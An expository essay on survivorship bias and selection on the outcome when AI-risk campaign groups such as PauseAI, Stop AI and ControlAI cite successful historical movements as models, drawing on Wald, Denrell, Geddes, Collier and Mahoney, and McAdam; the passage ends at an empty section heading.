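# Survivorship bias in choosing successful movements as models for AI advocacy

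## Past movements as models for AI campaigners

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted or won, because the others are not visible. Campaigners make this error when they take their strategy from well-remembered movements. People who campaign on the risks of artificial intelligence often look to such movements, citing the abolition of the slave trade, Gandhi's fasts, the American civil rights movement and the arms treaties of the Cold War.

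Stop AI and PauseAI disagree about breaking the law, but both cite the success of past movements. Members of Stop AI block the doors of AI companies. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) quotes the group's website, which appeals to history to claim that non-violent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Joseph Miller, who leads its British branch, finds hope in the abolitionists, who in Miller's view changed the public's mind "very quickly". Speed matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which quotes Miller, notes that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the Act of 1807 against the slave trade, and about thirty more before slavery itself ended. Each group can point to real victories,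 but these cannot settle whether campaigners should break the law, because neither group compares them with campaigns that used the same methods and lost.

### Wald's aircraft

The standard example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University, used the damage on returning planes to estimate how vulnerable aircraft were. In the usual telling, officers wanted to add armour where the returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to put it where those planes had none. The holes marked places where a plane could take a hit and keep flying, and planes hit in the worst places had not come back.

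Wald's memoranda of 1943 are more technical than the story. One worked example has 400 planes, of which 380 return: 320 without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Assume that only hits bring planes down, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*. A plane then survives two hits with probability *q*², so the 20 planes that came home with two holes stand for 20/*q*² planes that were on course to take two. The enemy hit 80 planes in all, the 60 that returned with holes and the 20 that never returned. Hence

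32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80,

which gives a *q* of about 0.85. Roughly one hit in seven was fatal. Wald could work this out from survivors alone because the air force knew how many planes had taken off. Nobody keeps such a register for social movements.

The missing number is the *base rate*, the share of all comparable campaigns that reach their goal, whatever their tactics. Social scientists call the wider fault *selection on the dependent variable*, or choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. A scholar who knows about the failures can still commit it by leaving them out.

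### Who campaigns on AI risk in 2026

Campaigners on AI risk disagree mainly about method. Some follow an *inside strategy*, working through officials, experts and companies, while others follow an *outside strategy* of public pressure and protest. Until a few years ago, nearly all AI safety advocates worked inside AI companies, governments and think tanks.

ControlAI, founded in 2023, has the most systematic inside strategy. It wants an international ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its plan, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to write policies against superintelligence, then explain them to everyone who matters in the democratic process and ask each person to take a stand. By the time ControlAI published *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, whose title gives the group's own estimate of its odds at that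 budget, its staff had held over 300 meetings with lawmakers, and 120 lawmakers publicly supported its campaign. ControlAI also buys advertising, and its supporters have sent legislators more than 200,000 messages, so its strategy is only roughly an inside one.

PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, is a federation of volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries. In its *Theory of Change*, it calls for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Hundreds marched with its British branch in London in November 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation that holds protests and sends volunteers to meet congressional offices.

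Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most mental tasks. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, two activists founded it in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them take illegal action. Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion now mentor it. Scholars would call Stop AI part of its movement's *radical flank*, the more extreme groups that may help or harm the moderate ones. In late 2025 it expelled a co-founder over a reported assault on a fellow member.

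In 2026 many organisers from other causes joined AI campaigns. The group Irreplaceable held a national walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners including the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, took over a new grassroots group in August, according to *Announcing Humans in Control*. Policy organisations have meanwhile turned to the courts. On 12 November four nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop the development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

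Opponents of AI campaigners organise too. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million, to back candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not. This looks like *countermobilisation*, the organised resistance that a campaign provokes from its targets or opponents.

### What they take from earlier movements

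PauseAI has published the fullest account of a strategy built on movement literature, Da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It begins with a legislator who is convinced by a briefing but does nothing because no voter has asked her to act. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support, which PauseAI intends to supply.

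PauseAI believes a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. It works on the mandate, the political will and the capacity to react, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. It sees the pause as a means to an end and would back a better one if it appeared, but thinks a movement needs one clear demand to gather around.

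AI campaigners take much of their framework from writers on social movements. Bill Moyer, an American activist, divided a movement's work among four roles: citizens make the concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda by defiance, and change agents organise the citizens. PauseAI casts itself as the change agent and uses its protests to show how many people support it. It takes the idea of the "moment of the whirlwind" from Mark and Paul Engler. This is a surge of participation after a triggering event, which only a movement already in place can use. The idea concerns *political opportunity*, the outside conditions, such as divided elites or a shocking event, that make a campaign easier to win. PauseAI also uses the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of what politicians notice in a movement: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

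The evidence behind these borrowings is uneven. Moyer first presented the model in the 1980s as an account of the stages of *successful* movements, so it doesn't show how often movements with all four roles failed. Da Rui and Fournes call it a practitioner's heuristic. Their use of Doug McAdam is sounder. McAdam studied Freedom Summer, the 1964 drive to register Black voters in Mississippi, and compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew. Social ties and earlier organising experience distinguished the two groups better than strength of conviction did. His sample therefore includes dropouts, but the study explains only who takes part in a movement, not whether the movement succeeds.

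In their post, Da Rui and Fournes also concede that the international moratorium on human cloning counts against their theory, because it came about without a strong constituency behind it. They answer that the incentives to press on with AI are far stronger. In the discussion below the post, PauseAI's side names Occupy Wall Street, a movement of shared dissent without a clear demand, as an example to avoid. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement on AI safety, expects crude slogans and misguided proposals to take over such a movement. Some support for this worry comes from a founding director of PauseAI Australia, who estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

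Other campaigners borrow less from past movements, often citing only a single victory. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Remmelt (2024) announced a sit-in at the company's gate. A reader objected that the post left the value of disruptive protest for others to work out. Remmelt lacked time for a full account but offered to point to examples where civil disobedience had worked, such as the 1963 Children's March by schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, and the British group Just Stop Oil, and then to discuss how the case of AI differs. Discussing the differences is sensible, but openly choosing examples because they worked is selection on the dependent variable.

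Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025, took Gandhi as a model. Jamie Harris argued in 2023 for the kind of pressure on companies that animal advocates had used successfully. Others in the AI safety community say outright that activists need only copy existing methods. ACT UP, the AIDS group whose protests helped change how the United States tests and approves drugs, is a popular example in general writing about protest, but few AI campaigners seem to cite it by name. PauseAI's long strategy post never mentions it.

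Campaigners also use treaties as models. An earlier version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that because treaties banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a treaty can also ban superhuman AI. Industry, however, found substitutes for CFCs. The argument depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases with which a new case is compared. If PauseAI had compared AI with technologies that states tried and failed to restrain, the same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion.

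AI campaigners give two accounts of the arms control of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, and that Washington and Moscow then backed away from nuclear war. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone, who organises for PauseAI US, writes instead that Carl Sagan and other scientists warned of nuclear winter, and that the United States then negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Comparing the effects of the march and the warning requires the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the campaign or tactic. Nobody can observe that, so researchers study it indirectly. *Process tracing* tests a causal claim within one case by checking whether each step it predicts left evidence, for instance in the papers of officials who supposedly reacted to the march. A *matched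 comparison* compares cases that are alike in most respects but had different outcomes.

Campaigners disagree about which movements succeeded. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel advised AI safety advocates to learn from climate activists, whose effective methods Hoel summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* counts it as progress that Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests brought the words "climate emergency" into the British Parliament. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* instead treats environmentalism as a warning, because it has drawn enormous public attention but generally missed its stated goals, such as lower emissions, partly for lack of focus. The disagreement is about *outcome coding*, the rule by which a researcher labels a campaign a success, a partial success or a failure. The climate movement's label depends on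 whether the rule measures attention, which the movement has won, or emissions, on which it has so far done badly.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* takes a more careful approach. It compares the group's recruitment of legislators with eight British campaigns, chosen for variety of method, scale and political context, and records the advantages each campaign had when it launched.

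### Özden's argument and the replies to it

In *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, James Özden (2025) argues that groups with very different strategies all cite past movements as proof, because history offers an example for almost any plausible theory of change. Özden works at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, and posted the essay in April 2025 on an effective altruism forum where much debate on AI safety takes place. Supporters of disruption can cite the Freedom Riders and ACT UP, supporters of technology the contraceptive pill, which Katharine McCormick funded, and supporters of patient organising Ella Baker and Cesar Chavez. Supporters of insider advocacy can point to the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights and its part in the Civil Rights Acts of 1960 and 1964, and supporters of democratic participation to the citizens' assembly that preceded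 the end of Ireland's abortion ban.

The American civil rights movement supports three of these five theories. It combined disruption, organising and insiders, so we cannot rank those theories from its victory alone.

Özden argues that confirmation bias leads people to pick the cases that fit what they already believe and overlook those in which their strategy failed, such as democracy protests that ended in harsher regimes. This differs from survivorship bias, in which the failures are hidden to begin with, but each bias makes the other worse because someone looking for support finds little evidence against their view. Özden proposes that researchers set criteria for relevant evidence before reading it, and ask how convincing a study that supports their view would seem if it favoured the other side. Özden does not conclude that all strategies work equally well or that history is useless.

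A commenter called D0TheMath thought even this was too humble, arguing that people can study why movements won by looking at the structure of their problem and their likely allies and enemies. In this account, civil disobedience worked for civil rights because the police used ugly violence against people doing something as peaceful as sitting in a seat, and film of it exposed the injustice of the law. Throwing soup at a Van Gogh exposes no such injustice, so D0TheMath judged it counterproductive.

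The reply has force, because applying a past success to a new case requires knowing the mechanism behind it. But people can easily come up with a mechanism once they know the result. When David Mathers asked for evidence that the soup had done harm, Michael Dickens, who had recently read much of the research on protest, answered that there was little evidence and that it weakly favoured a positive effect.

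Özden's own explanation was luck and timing. The founders of Extinction Rebellion had run very similar campaigns a year before its launch without much success, but the group then spread around the world. This is close to a matched comparison, since the people were the same and the methods similar, but it cannot separate chance from a better political moment. Another commenter, Siebe Rozendal, replied that luck is also something to learn from a case, because it means that copying the method will not be enough. D0TheMath agreed that one should always ask whether a success or failure was a fluke, though this can only be asked of failures that someone recorded.

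Ian Turner suggested that organisations may weigh the options in private but project confidence in public, because politics is adversarial and opponents can exploit doubt. If so, the victories a campaign lists on its website are poor evidence of how it chose its strategy.

Holly Elmore's comment fits that suggestion. She wished the forum were more forgiving of her having no great literature to follow, and wrote that most of her decisions at PauseAI US rest on her own model of the world. She expects local conditions, the particulars of AI and her own leadership style to matter more than which approach is best, all else being equal. A campaigner who works this way does not copy winners, but she still has to find out when her model is wrong. Comparable failed campaigns are one of the few outside checks she has.

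## How studying only winners misleads

A campaigner who studies only winners can make four mistakes. She can credit a win to a tactic that nearly every campaign uses, admire a risky tactic because she doesn't see the campaigns where it ended in disaster, fail to distinguish good strategy from good timing, or underrate a tactic that helps. Some of these errors make a tactic look better than it is and others make it look worse, so she cannot correct for them by discounting every success story by the same amount.

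### Common tactics look effective

In an invented example, 80 of 100 campaigns protest, and every campaign has a 10% chance of winning whether or not it protests. The expected result is that 8 of the protesting campaigns win and 2 of the others do. Someone who looks only at those ten winners will find that 80% of them protested and may conclude that protest works, although in this example it has no effect. Protesting campaigns win 8 times out of 80, or 10%, the same rate as for all campaigns.

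A tactic can lower a campaign's chances of winning and still be used by most of the winners. If 80 campaigns protest with a 10% chance of winning each, and 20 avoid protest with a 20% chance each, then on average 8 of the protesting campaigns and 4 of the others will win. Two-thirds of the winners will have protested, even though protest halved their chances.

Both examples follow from a rule of probability:

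(share of winners that used the tactic) ÷ (share of all campaigns that used it) = (success rate with the tactic) ÷ (base rate).

The share of winners that protested, divided by the share of all campaigns that protested, equals the success rate of protesting campaigns divided by the overall success rate. Both ratios equal 1 when protest has no effect. In the example where protest does harm, the first is 67% over 80% and the second is 10% over 12%, so both are about 0.83. Someone studying winners can therefore find out whether protesting campaigns beat the average by fairly estimating the share of comparable campaigns that protested, without a file on every failure. The result is still only a correlation, because campaigns that protest may also be larger or more desperate than the rest.

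In a well-known paper in political science, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) argues that a researcher who studies only the fastest-growing countries learns what they have in common, but not whether slow-growing countries have it too. Jerker Denrell, who taught organisational behaviour at Stanford, gave his students the example that all successful executives brush their teeth, which doesn't show that brushing helped them succeed (reported in Krakovsky, 2004).

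Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since a founder without them would give up before losing much money. Organisers who are devoted and persuasive enough can likewise keep a bad plan alive for years.

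Knowing about the problem does not seem to protect people from it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new firm. The participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. According to CSSLab (2022), a co-author's research group, such stories still lead readers to false conclusions. The experiment was about companies, but a list of successful movements on a campaign's website is similarly selective.

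### Risky tactics look better than they are

Another example, again with invented numbers, compares two tactics that 100 campaigns each try. Tactic R wins 15 times, backfires 35 times and changes nothing 50 times. Tactic Q wins 10 times, backfires 5 times and changes nothing 85 times. R accounts for 15 of the 25 wins, so someone who reads only success stories will prefer it. But if a win counts as +1 and a backfire as −1, R averages −0.20 per campaign and Q averages +0.05.

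A full count of wins and losses would correct the mistake in the protest example, but not here, because R does win more often than Q. A researcher who records each campaign only as "won" or "did not win" will still recommend R. Her outcome coding has to separate the campaigns that achieved nothing from those that left their cause worse off.

The better choice also depends on how much good a win does compared with the harm of a backfire. If one win makes up for *w* backfires, R averages 0.15*w* − 0.35 and Q averages 0.10*w* − 0.05, so R is better when *w* is above 6. Some campaigners on AI risk might choose R on the grounds that if the present course ends in catastrophe, a backfire can't make things much worse. The argument is coherent, but it needs an estimate of how often the tactic backfires, which nobody can get from a list of winners.

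Denrell described the general problem in the 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Managers learn by watching other organisations, but many of those that failed are no longer there to watch, and books and the business press focus on the most successful survivors. Denrell showed that a risky practice can then seem to improve performance even if the two are unrelated across all organisations.

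A later review, *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, describes the model. Each organisation's performance is a random draw from a bell curve with its own average and spread, and only organisations above a certain threshold survive. The survivors' expected performance then rises with the spread. Organisations with variable results land more often at both extremes, but those at the bottom disappear, so observers see only those at the top.

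A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose a cautious practice and a risky one both produce an average performance of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively, and every organisation that performs below −1 closes. About 84% of the cautious organisations survive, and their average performance is 0.29. Only 69% of the risky ones survive, but their average is 1.02. Anyone comparing only the survivors would conclude that the risky practice is much better, although it doesn't improve average performance and organisations that use it are nearly twice as likely to close.

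Denrell concluded that people who study only surviving organisations will overrate practices that are unreliable or that concentrate resources in one place. Popular business books, for example, advised companies to focus on a single core product and listed successful companies that had done so. Denrell told Krakovsky that Kodak and Xerox had been focused too. PauseAI and ControlAI likewise think that a campaign needs focus. They may be right, but successful single-issue campaigns are weak evidence for this, because focused campaigns would be prominent among the winners even if focus did not help on average.

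Organisations that follow a losing strategy tend to close or change course, and the record of what they tried is lost. Even when the record survives, people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result. Denrell's example was that people see a decision as visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. A hunger strike is likely to be judged favourably in the same way if a new law follows soon after.

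The number of campaigns that try a tactic can also mislead. Extreme results are more likely in large samples, so the most spectacular victory will probably have involved a popular tactic. The sociologists Strang and Macy used this to explain management fads, in which firms copy the top performer, who is probably doing what many firms do. An average over a few cases varies widely, however, so the tactic with the best success rate is often one that hardly anyone has used.

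Movements that have lasted, or whose fame has lasted, may not be the best run. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates 50 firms, each either skilled or unskilled and each given a lasting amount of luck at its founding. In every period, the worst-performing tenth close and new firms replace them. If luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck has a long tail, so that a few firms are enormously lucky, the share rises at first and then falls back towards one half. Firms that have survived 100 periods are then less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

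Long survival requires an extreme result, and when luck has a long tail, extreme results come mostly from luck. In one version of the model, skill adds 1 point to performance. Two thirds of firms scoring above 1 are skilled, but only about 53% of those scoring above 10 are, because a firm lucky enough to get that far hardly needed the extra point. This result depends on luck persisting. When the model draws luck afresh in every period, firms that survive many periods have passed many separate tests, and they are better. Nobody has measured which version is closer to social movements. A movement that owes its fame to one early piece of luck resembles the version with persistent luck, while one that kept winning under several governments resembles the version with fresh draws.

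### Strategy and opportunity become hard to separate

Campaigners often say that a victory needs both a sound strategy and a political opportunity. PauseAI makes a similar assumption in its plan, expecting a triggering event to help only a movement that is already in place. The table shows 400 invented campaigns, split evenly by whether they have a sound strategy and whether they have an opportunity. In one column, campaigns with both have a 40% chance of winning and the rest have no chance. In the other, either advantage is enough for a 40% chance.

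| Strategy | Opportunity | Campaigns | Winners if both are needed | Winners if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Good | Poor | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Poor | Good | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Poor | Poor | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If winning requires both a good strategy and a good opportunity, all 40 winners had both. An organiser can credit the strategy and a historian can credit the opportunity, and studying only the winners can't settle their disagreement. Comparing winners with losers shows that a good strategy raises the chance of winning from zero to 40% when the opportunity is good, and makes no difference when the opportunity is poor.

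If either a good strategy or a good opportunity is enough to win, there are 120 winners. Half of the 80 winners with a good opportunity had a good strategy, as did all 40 winners without a good opportunity. Across all the movements, including the losers, good strategy was equally common in good times and bad. But among the winners, strategy and opportunity look like substitutes, and an observer might even conclude that good times make campaigners careless. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, in which two unrelated causes appear related when one looks only at cases where their common effect occurred.

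The same pattern can appear when neither cause substitutes for the other. Suppose a movement has a 10% chance of winning with neither a good strategy nor a good opportunity, 30% with one of them and 50% with both, so that the two effects add up. Good strategy then appears in 75% of the winners that had a poor opportunity, but in only 63% of those that had a good one.

To separate the effects of readiness and triggers in PauseAI's theory, a researcher needs to study movements that were ready when no trigger came, and triggers that came when no movement was ready. The campaigns that Extinction Rebellion's founders ran before its launch may be an example of a movement that was ready too early.

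### Real effects look weaker

Studying only winners can also hide how much something helps. In an invented example, three small campaigns shift public opinion by 0, 10 and 20 points, and three large ones shift it by 10, 20 and 30, with luck causing the differences within each group. On average, the large campaigns do 10 points better. A study of only the campaigns that shifted opinion by at least 20 points would include one small campaign, at 20, and two large ones, at 20 and 30. Among these winners, the large campaigns do only 5 points better on average, because the one small campaign included was lucky enough to make up for its size.

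Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate the effect with hypothetical regional governments, comparing each one's performance with how civic-minded its society is. Across all the governments, each extra point of civic-mindedness is associated with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among those that score at least 120 for performance, on a scale reaching 200, the figure drops to 0.18. Choosing cases by their outcome can be expected to weaken the measured relationship in this way when there is one suspected cause, and usually does when there are several.

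Collier and Mahoney argue that even a researcher who only wants to know why some winners did better than others, without generalising further, should look at the wider set of cases. In their example, two high-performing governments differ widely in performance. Civic-mindedness appears to explain almost all of that gap when the full data are analysed, but hardly any of it when only high performers are compared.

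Choosing cases by the suspected cause does not distort the slope in this way, provided the relationship is linear. A researcher who wants to know whether hunger strikes work would therefore do better to study hunger strikes, whatever their outcome, than to study successful campaigns. She also needs some campaigns without hunger strikes to tell what the strikes added.

Close study of a few famous victories carries a different risk. It will turn up unusual ingredients, such as a gifted leader or a well-timed scandal, that may well have mattered in those cases, but it is a mistake to assume they matter as much everywhere. Collier and Mahoney suspect Michael Porter of this mistake in *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, which studied ten successful trading nations and concluded that each must find its own way. Whatever helped all ten succeed would not have varied among them, so Porter was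 likely to miss it. Someone who compares only successful movements may conclude for the same reason that each was unique.

### Geddes's retests

Geddes tested the danger by checking claims from well-known studies against cases not chosen for their outcomes. Her best-known example is the claim that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow. Many scholars had concluded this from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept workers under tight control.

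Barbara Geddes used American government reports on human rights to score labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned or state-controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. In seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across all the developing countries in her sample, they accounted for only 7%, and more repression was associated with slightly slower growth. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, the figure was 1%. Governments of slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as those of fast-growing ones.

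The East Asian result also shows how researchers can select for success without noticing. Specialists had picked those countries by region, but East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region was close to choosing by growth. Picking well-documented movements probably has a similar effect, since people write more about movements that won.

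Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because a comparison of two variables leaves out too much. Collier and Mahoney doubt that selection bias explains her result. Selecting fast-growing countries should have weakened the relationship between repression and growth, but she found it strongest among them. Collier and Mahoney also object that Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, which are in the East Asian group, seem to be missing from the set of more advanced countries. In Chile and Argentina, harsh repression followed an economic crisis in which powerful labour movements had played a part. They think a substantial positive relationship would appear if these cases were added or recoded.

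Their objection on direction is correct, but it refutes only part of her argument. Like the hypothetical 80 protesting campaigns, her wider set of real cases shows that a feature shared by all the celebrated cases can be just as common elsewhere. This finding depends less on the scores for Chile and Argentina than the exact correlations do.

Geddes's second retest concerns a study's end date. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that Chile's rival groups might eventually learn that pushing up prices and wages gained them nothing. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign of learning, and the two calm years looked like the work of one conservative president. Collier and Mahoney reply that Hirschman had allowed for the opposite outcome in a sentence that Geddes left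 out of her quotation, and that stopping at an unusual moment causes unpredictable errors rather than a consistent bias. Either way, a movement can look like a success or a failure depending on the year in which its historian stops.

The third study was Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, on France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that foreign military pressure leads to revolution when a country's upper class is strong enough to block reform and its peasant villages are independent enough to revolt. Geddes found nine Latin American countries that met the domestic conditions. She counted foreign pressure only when a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. She found seven defeats without a revolution, two revolutions without a defeat (Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979), and one case that fitted Skocpol's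 argument, Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952.

Collier and Mahoney object that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, and had expressly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. Revolutions in former colonies may have different causes, in which case the retest shows little about her theory. This defence is fair because Skocpol set those limits in the book itself, and it would be much weaker if she had set them after seeing the Latin American cases. Campaigners who say that a failed movement was too different to count should likewise have set their criteria for comparison before they knew it had failed.

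### What successes alone can show

Some methodologists reject winner-only research outright. In a widely used 1994 textbook, King, Keohane and Verba wrote that from such studies "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" of an outcome. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far, and Geddes herself calls such studies ideal for examining how an outcome came about and for finding possible causes. When little is known about an outcome, a close study of one or two cases may also teach more than a broad survey by someone who does not yet know what to measure. Successes can support at least three kinds of conclusion, each with its own requirements.

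A single success disproves the claim that something cannot happen. The moratorium on human cloning, for example, shows that a moratorium does not always need a mass movement. But the success must be real, and it must have overcome the obstacle now in question. If Da Rui and Fournes are right that the incentives are far stronger with AI, the cloning example does not show that a moratorium on AI could be achieved without a mass movement. It also does not show how likely success is.

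**Necessary conditions.** A condition is *necessary* if no campaign wins without it, and *sufficient* if every campaign that has it wins. Researchers can test whether a condition is necessary by studying only winners, because a winner that lacked it would refute the claim and no losing campaign could. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the underlying procedure as the method of agreement, which compares cases that share an outcome and eliminates every factor that some of them lacked. Collier and Mahoney defend it as a weak but genuine way to eliminate explanations.

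The method requires the researcher to define the condition and winning in advance. Otherwise, she can stretch "public pressure" until every winner had some. She also has to search honestly for winners that lacked the condition, including obscure ones. Finding none means little if the condition is common among campaigns in general, so she needs to know how common it is. If 80% of all campaigns protest and protest makes no difference, there is still an 11% chance that ten winners picked at random will all have protested. If only half of all campaigns protest, the chance is about one in a thousand.

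A researcher who studies only winners can never show that a condition is sufficient for success, because that requires finding campaigns that had the condition and checking whether any of them lost. In Geddes's Latin American cases, the seven defeats without a revolution count against the idea that defeat is sufficient for revolution when the domestic conditions are right, but they are no evidence against its being necessary. The two revolutions without a defeat do bear on whether it is necessary. Geddes points out that even these do not refute Skocpol, because both countries may have faced some milder foreign pressure that her own strict measure missed.

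Few conditions for political success are necessary, and most only improve the odds. Different combinations of conditions may also produce the same result. Collier and Mahoney recommend the work of the sociologist Charles Ragin, who started from this assumption and used Boolean algebra to identify the combinations. If a movement can win through either insiders or mass protest, neither is necessary for success in general, though each may have been indispensable to the movements that relied on it.

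Through process tracing, a single success can also support a claim about what caused it. Suppose organisers credit a march in June with a bill that a minister introduced in September. If they are right, officials should not have finished drafting the bill in May. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive, although passing does little to prove it. A private note in July advising the minister to act because of the march would be a smoking gun, because such a note would be unlikely unless the march had mattered. Its absence would prove little, since officials don't write everything down.

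The method requires a claim specific enough to predict evidence at each step, access to the records where that evidence would appear, and an equally serious search for evidence of rival explanations. The more separate predictions it can check within what looks like a single case, the stronger it is. A campaign's memoirs are rarely enough, because the people who write them have reason to remember their own part.

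Historians may disagree about what caused an event even when the records are good. Harris (2019), in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, asks whether the March on Washington of August 1963 was crucial to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and notes that other peaceful demonstrations, violent resistance or wider circumstances may have mattered more. Historians still disagree about the causes of the First World War after a century of work. Some of that disagreement may arise because academic careers reward new interpretations more than old ones. Harris nevertheless ended the research much less confident in lessons from single cases. In Harris's view, a pattern that recurs across successful movements and is absent from failed ones is far stronger evidence. Some datasets of movements now include enough failures to look for such patterns.

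As Collier and Mahoney insist, process tracing cannot make up for how a case was chosen, because knowing an extreme case better does not make it typical. An organiser might prove from a minister's papers that a march produced a bill and still not know how many similar marches ministers ignored.

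## What research that includes failed campaigns finds

Besides the marches that ministers ignored, the record leaves out campaigns that fell apart before they could march and many people with a serious grievance who never organised. In *bias in social movement research*, the sociologist Fabio Rojas separates two resulting errors. *Survivor bias* means studying only movements that mobilised people, and *success bias* means studying only movements that got what they wanted. Both are forms of survivorship bias, but a researcher can avoid one and still commit the other. For example, a study of 50 protest movements, half of which lost, has no success bias but still leaves out people who never protested. Rojas also describes a *progressive bias*, a preference for left-wing movements.

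### Places where nobody organised

To count the movements that never formed, a researcher needs a list of places where one might have formed. Doug McAdam, whose work on Freedom Summer is cited by PauseAI, and Hilary Boudet made their list from proposed energy projects that required a formal review under American environmental law because they posed a significant environmental risk. They chose 20 communities that faced such a project, then looked at how many fought it.

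In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam reports that "exactly one" of 20 communities produced a movement. Residents held 28 protests in total, 24 of them in that community, and even that movement was tame and short-lived. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the local project as a source of jobs.

*To Act or Not to Act*, an article by Rachel Wright and Boudet on what appear to be the same 20 communities, counts movements in 10 of them. The two counts probably differ because the studies defined a movement differently, since a researcher who requires sustained protest will count fewer movements than one who includes quieter opposition. Even by the higher count, half of the communities had no movement, although forty years of theory would have led scholars to expect conflict in all of them.

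The seriousness of the threat did not predict who would organise. McAdam concluded that people act on a threat only once they see it as one, and that this depends on discussion within groups they already belong to. Wright and Boudet likewise argued that a community's circumstances, such as its economy and experience of similar industry, shape whether residents want to resist, and that residents also need the capacity to do so. In *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects*, from their book on the project, McAdam and Boudet (2012) used a later version of Charles Ragin's Boolean method to search for "recipes", or combinations of conditions that go with more or less mobilisation. With only 20 cases, some recipes will fit by chance.

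In a 1982 experiment, many people who recognised an injustice still did nothing. William Gamson and two colleagues paid 33 groups of strangers to discuss "community standards" on video. The organisers told them that an oil company was taking a petrol station away from its owner on moral grounds, then pressed them increasingly hard for statements that would help the company. By the end it was obvious that the company was using them to win a court case. Slightly fewer than half the groups resisted. McAdam suggests that the others had trouble partly because strangers have no shared identity to act on.

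These results bear on PauseAI's expectation that a shocking event will lead people to protest. McAdam warns that for every opportunity that seems to set off a movement, countless others do not, and scholars who start from famous movements never see those others. McAdam also thinks most new movements die quickly unless their first action clearly works. About 90 to 95% of Black riders observed the one-day bus boycott that began the larger campaign in Montgomery, Alabama. If only half had done so, McAdam expects that people would have become pessimistic. This guess is plausible, but McAdam admits that scholars have almost no data on what makes such early efforts succeed, because they have studied so few that failed.

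### Groups that formed and faded

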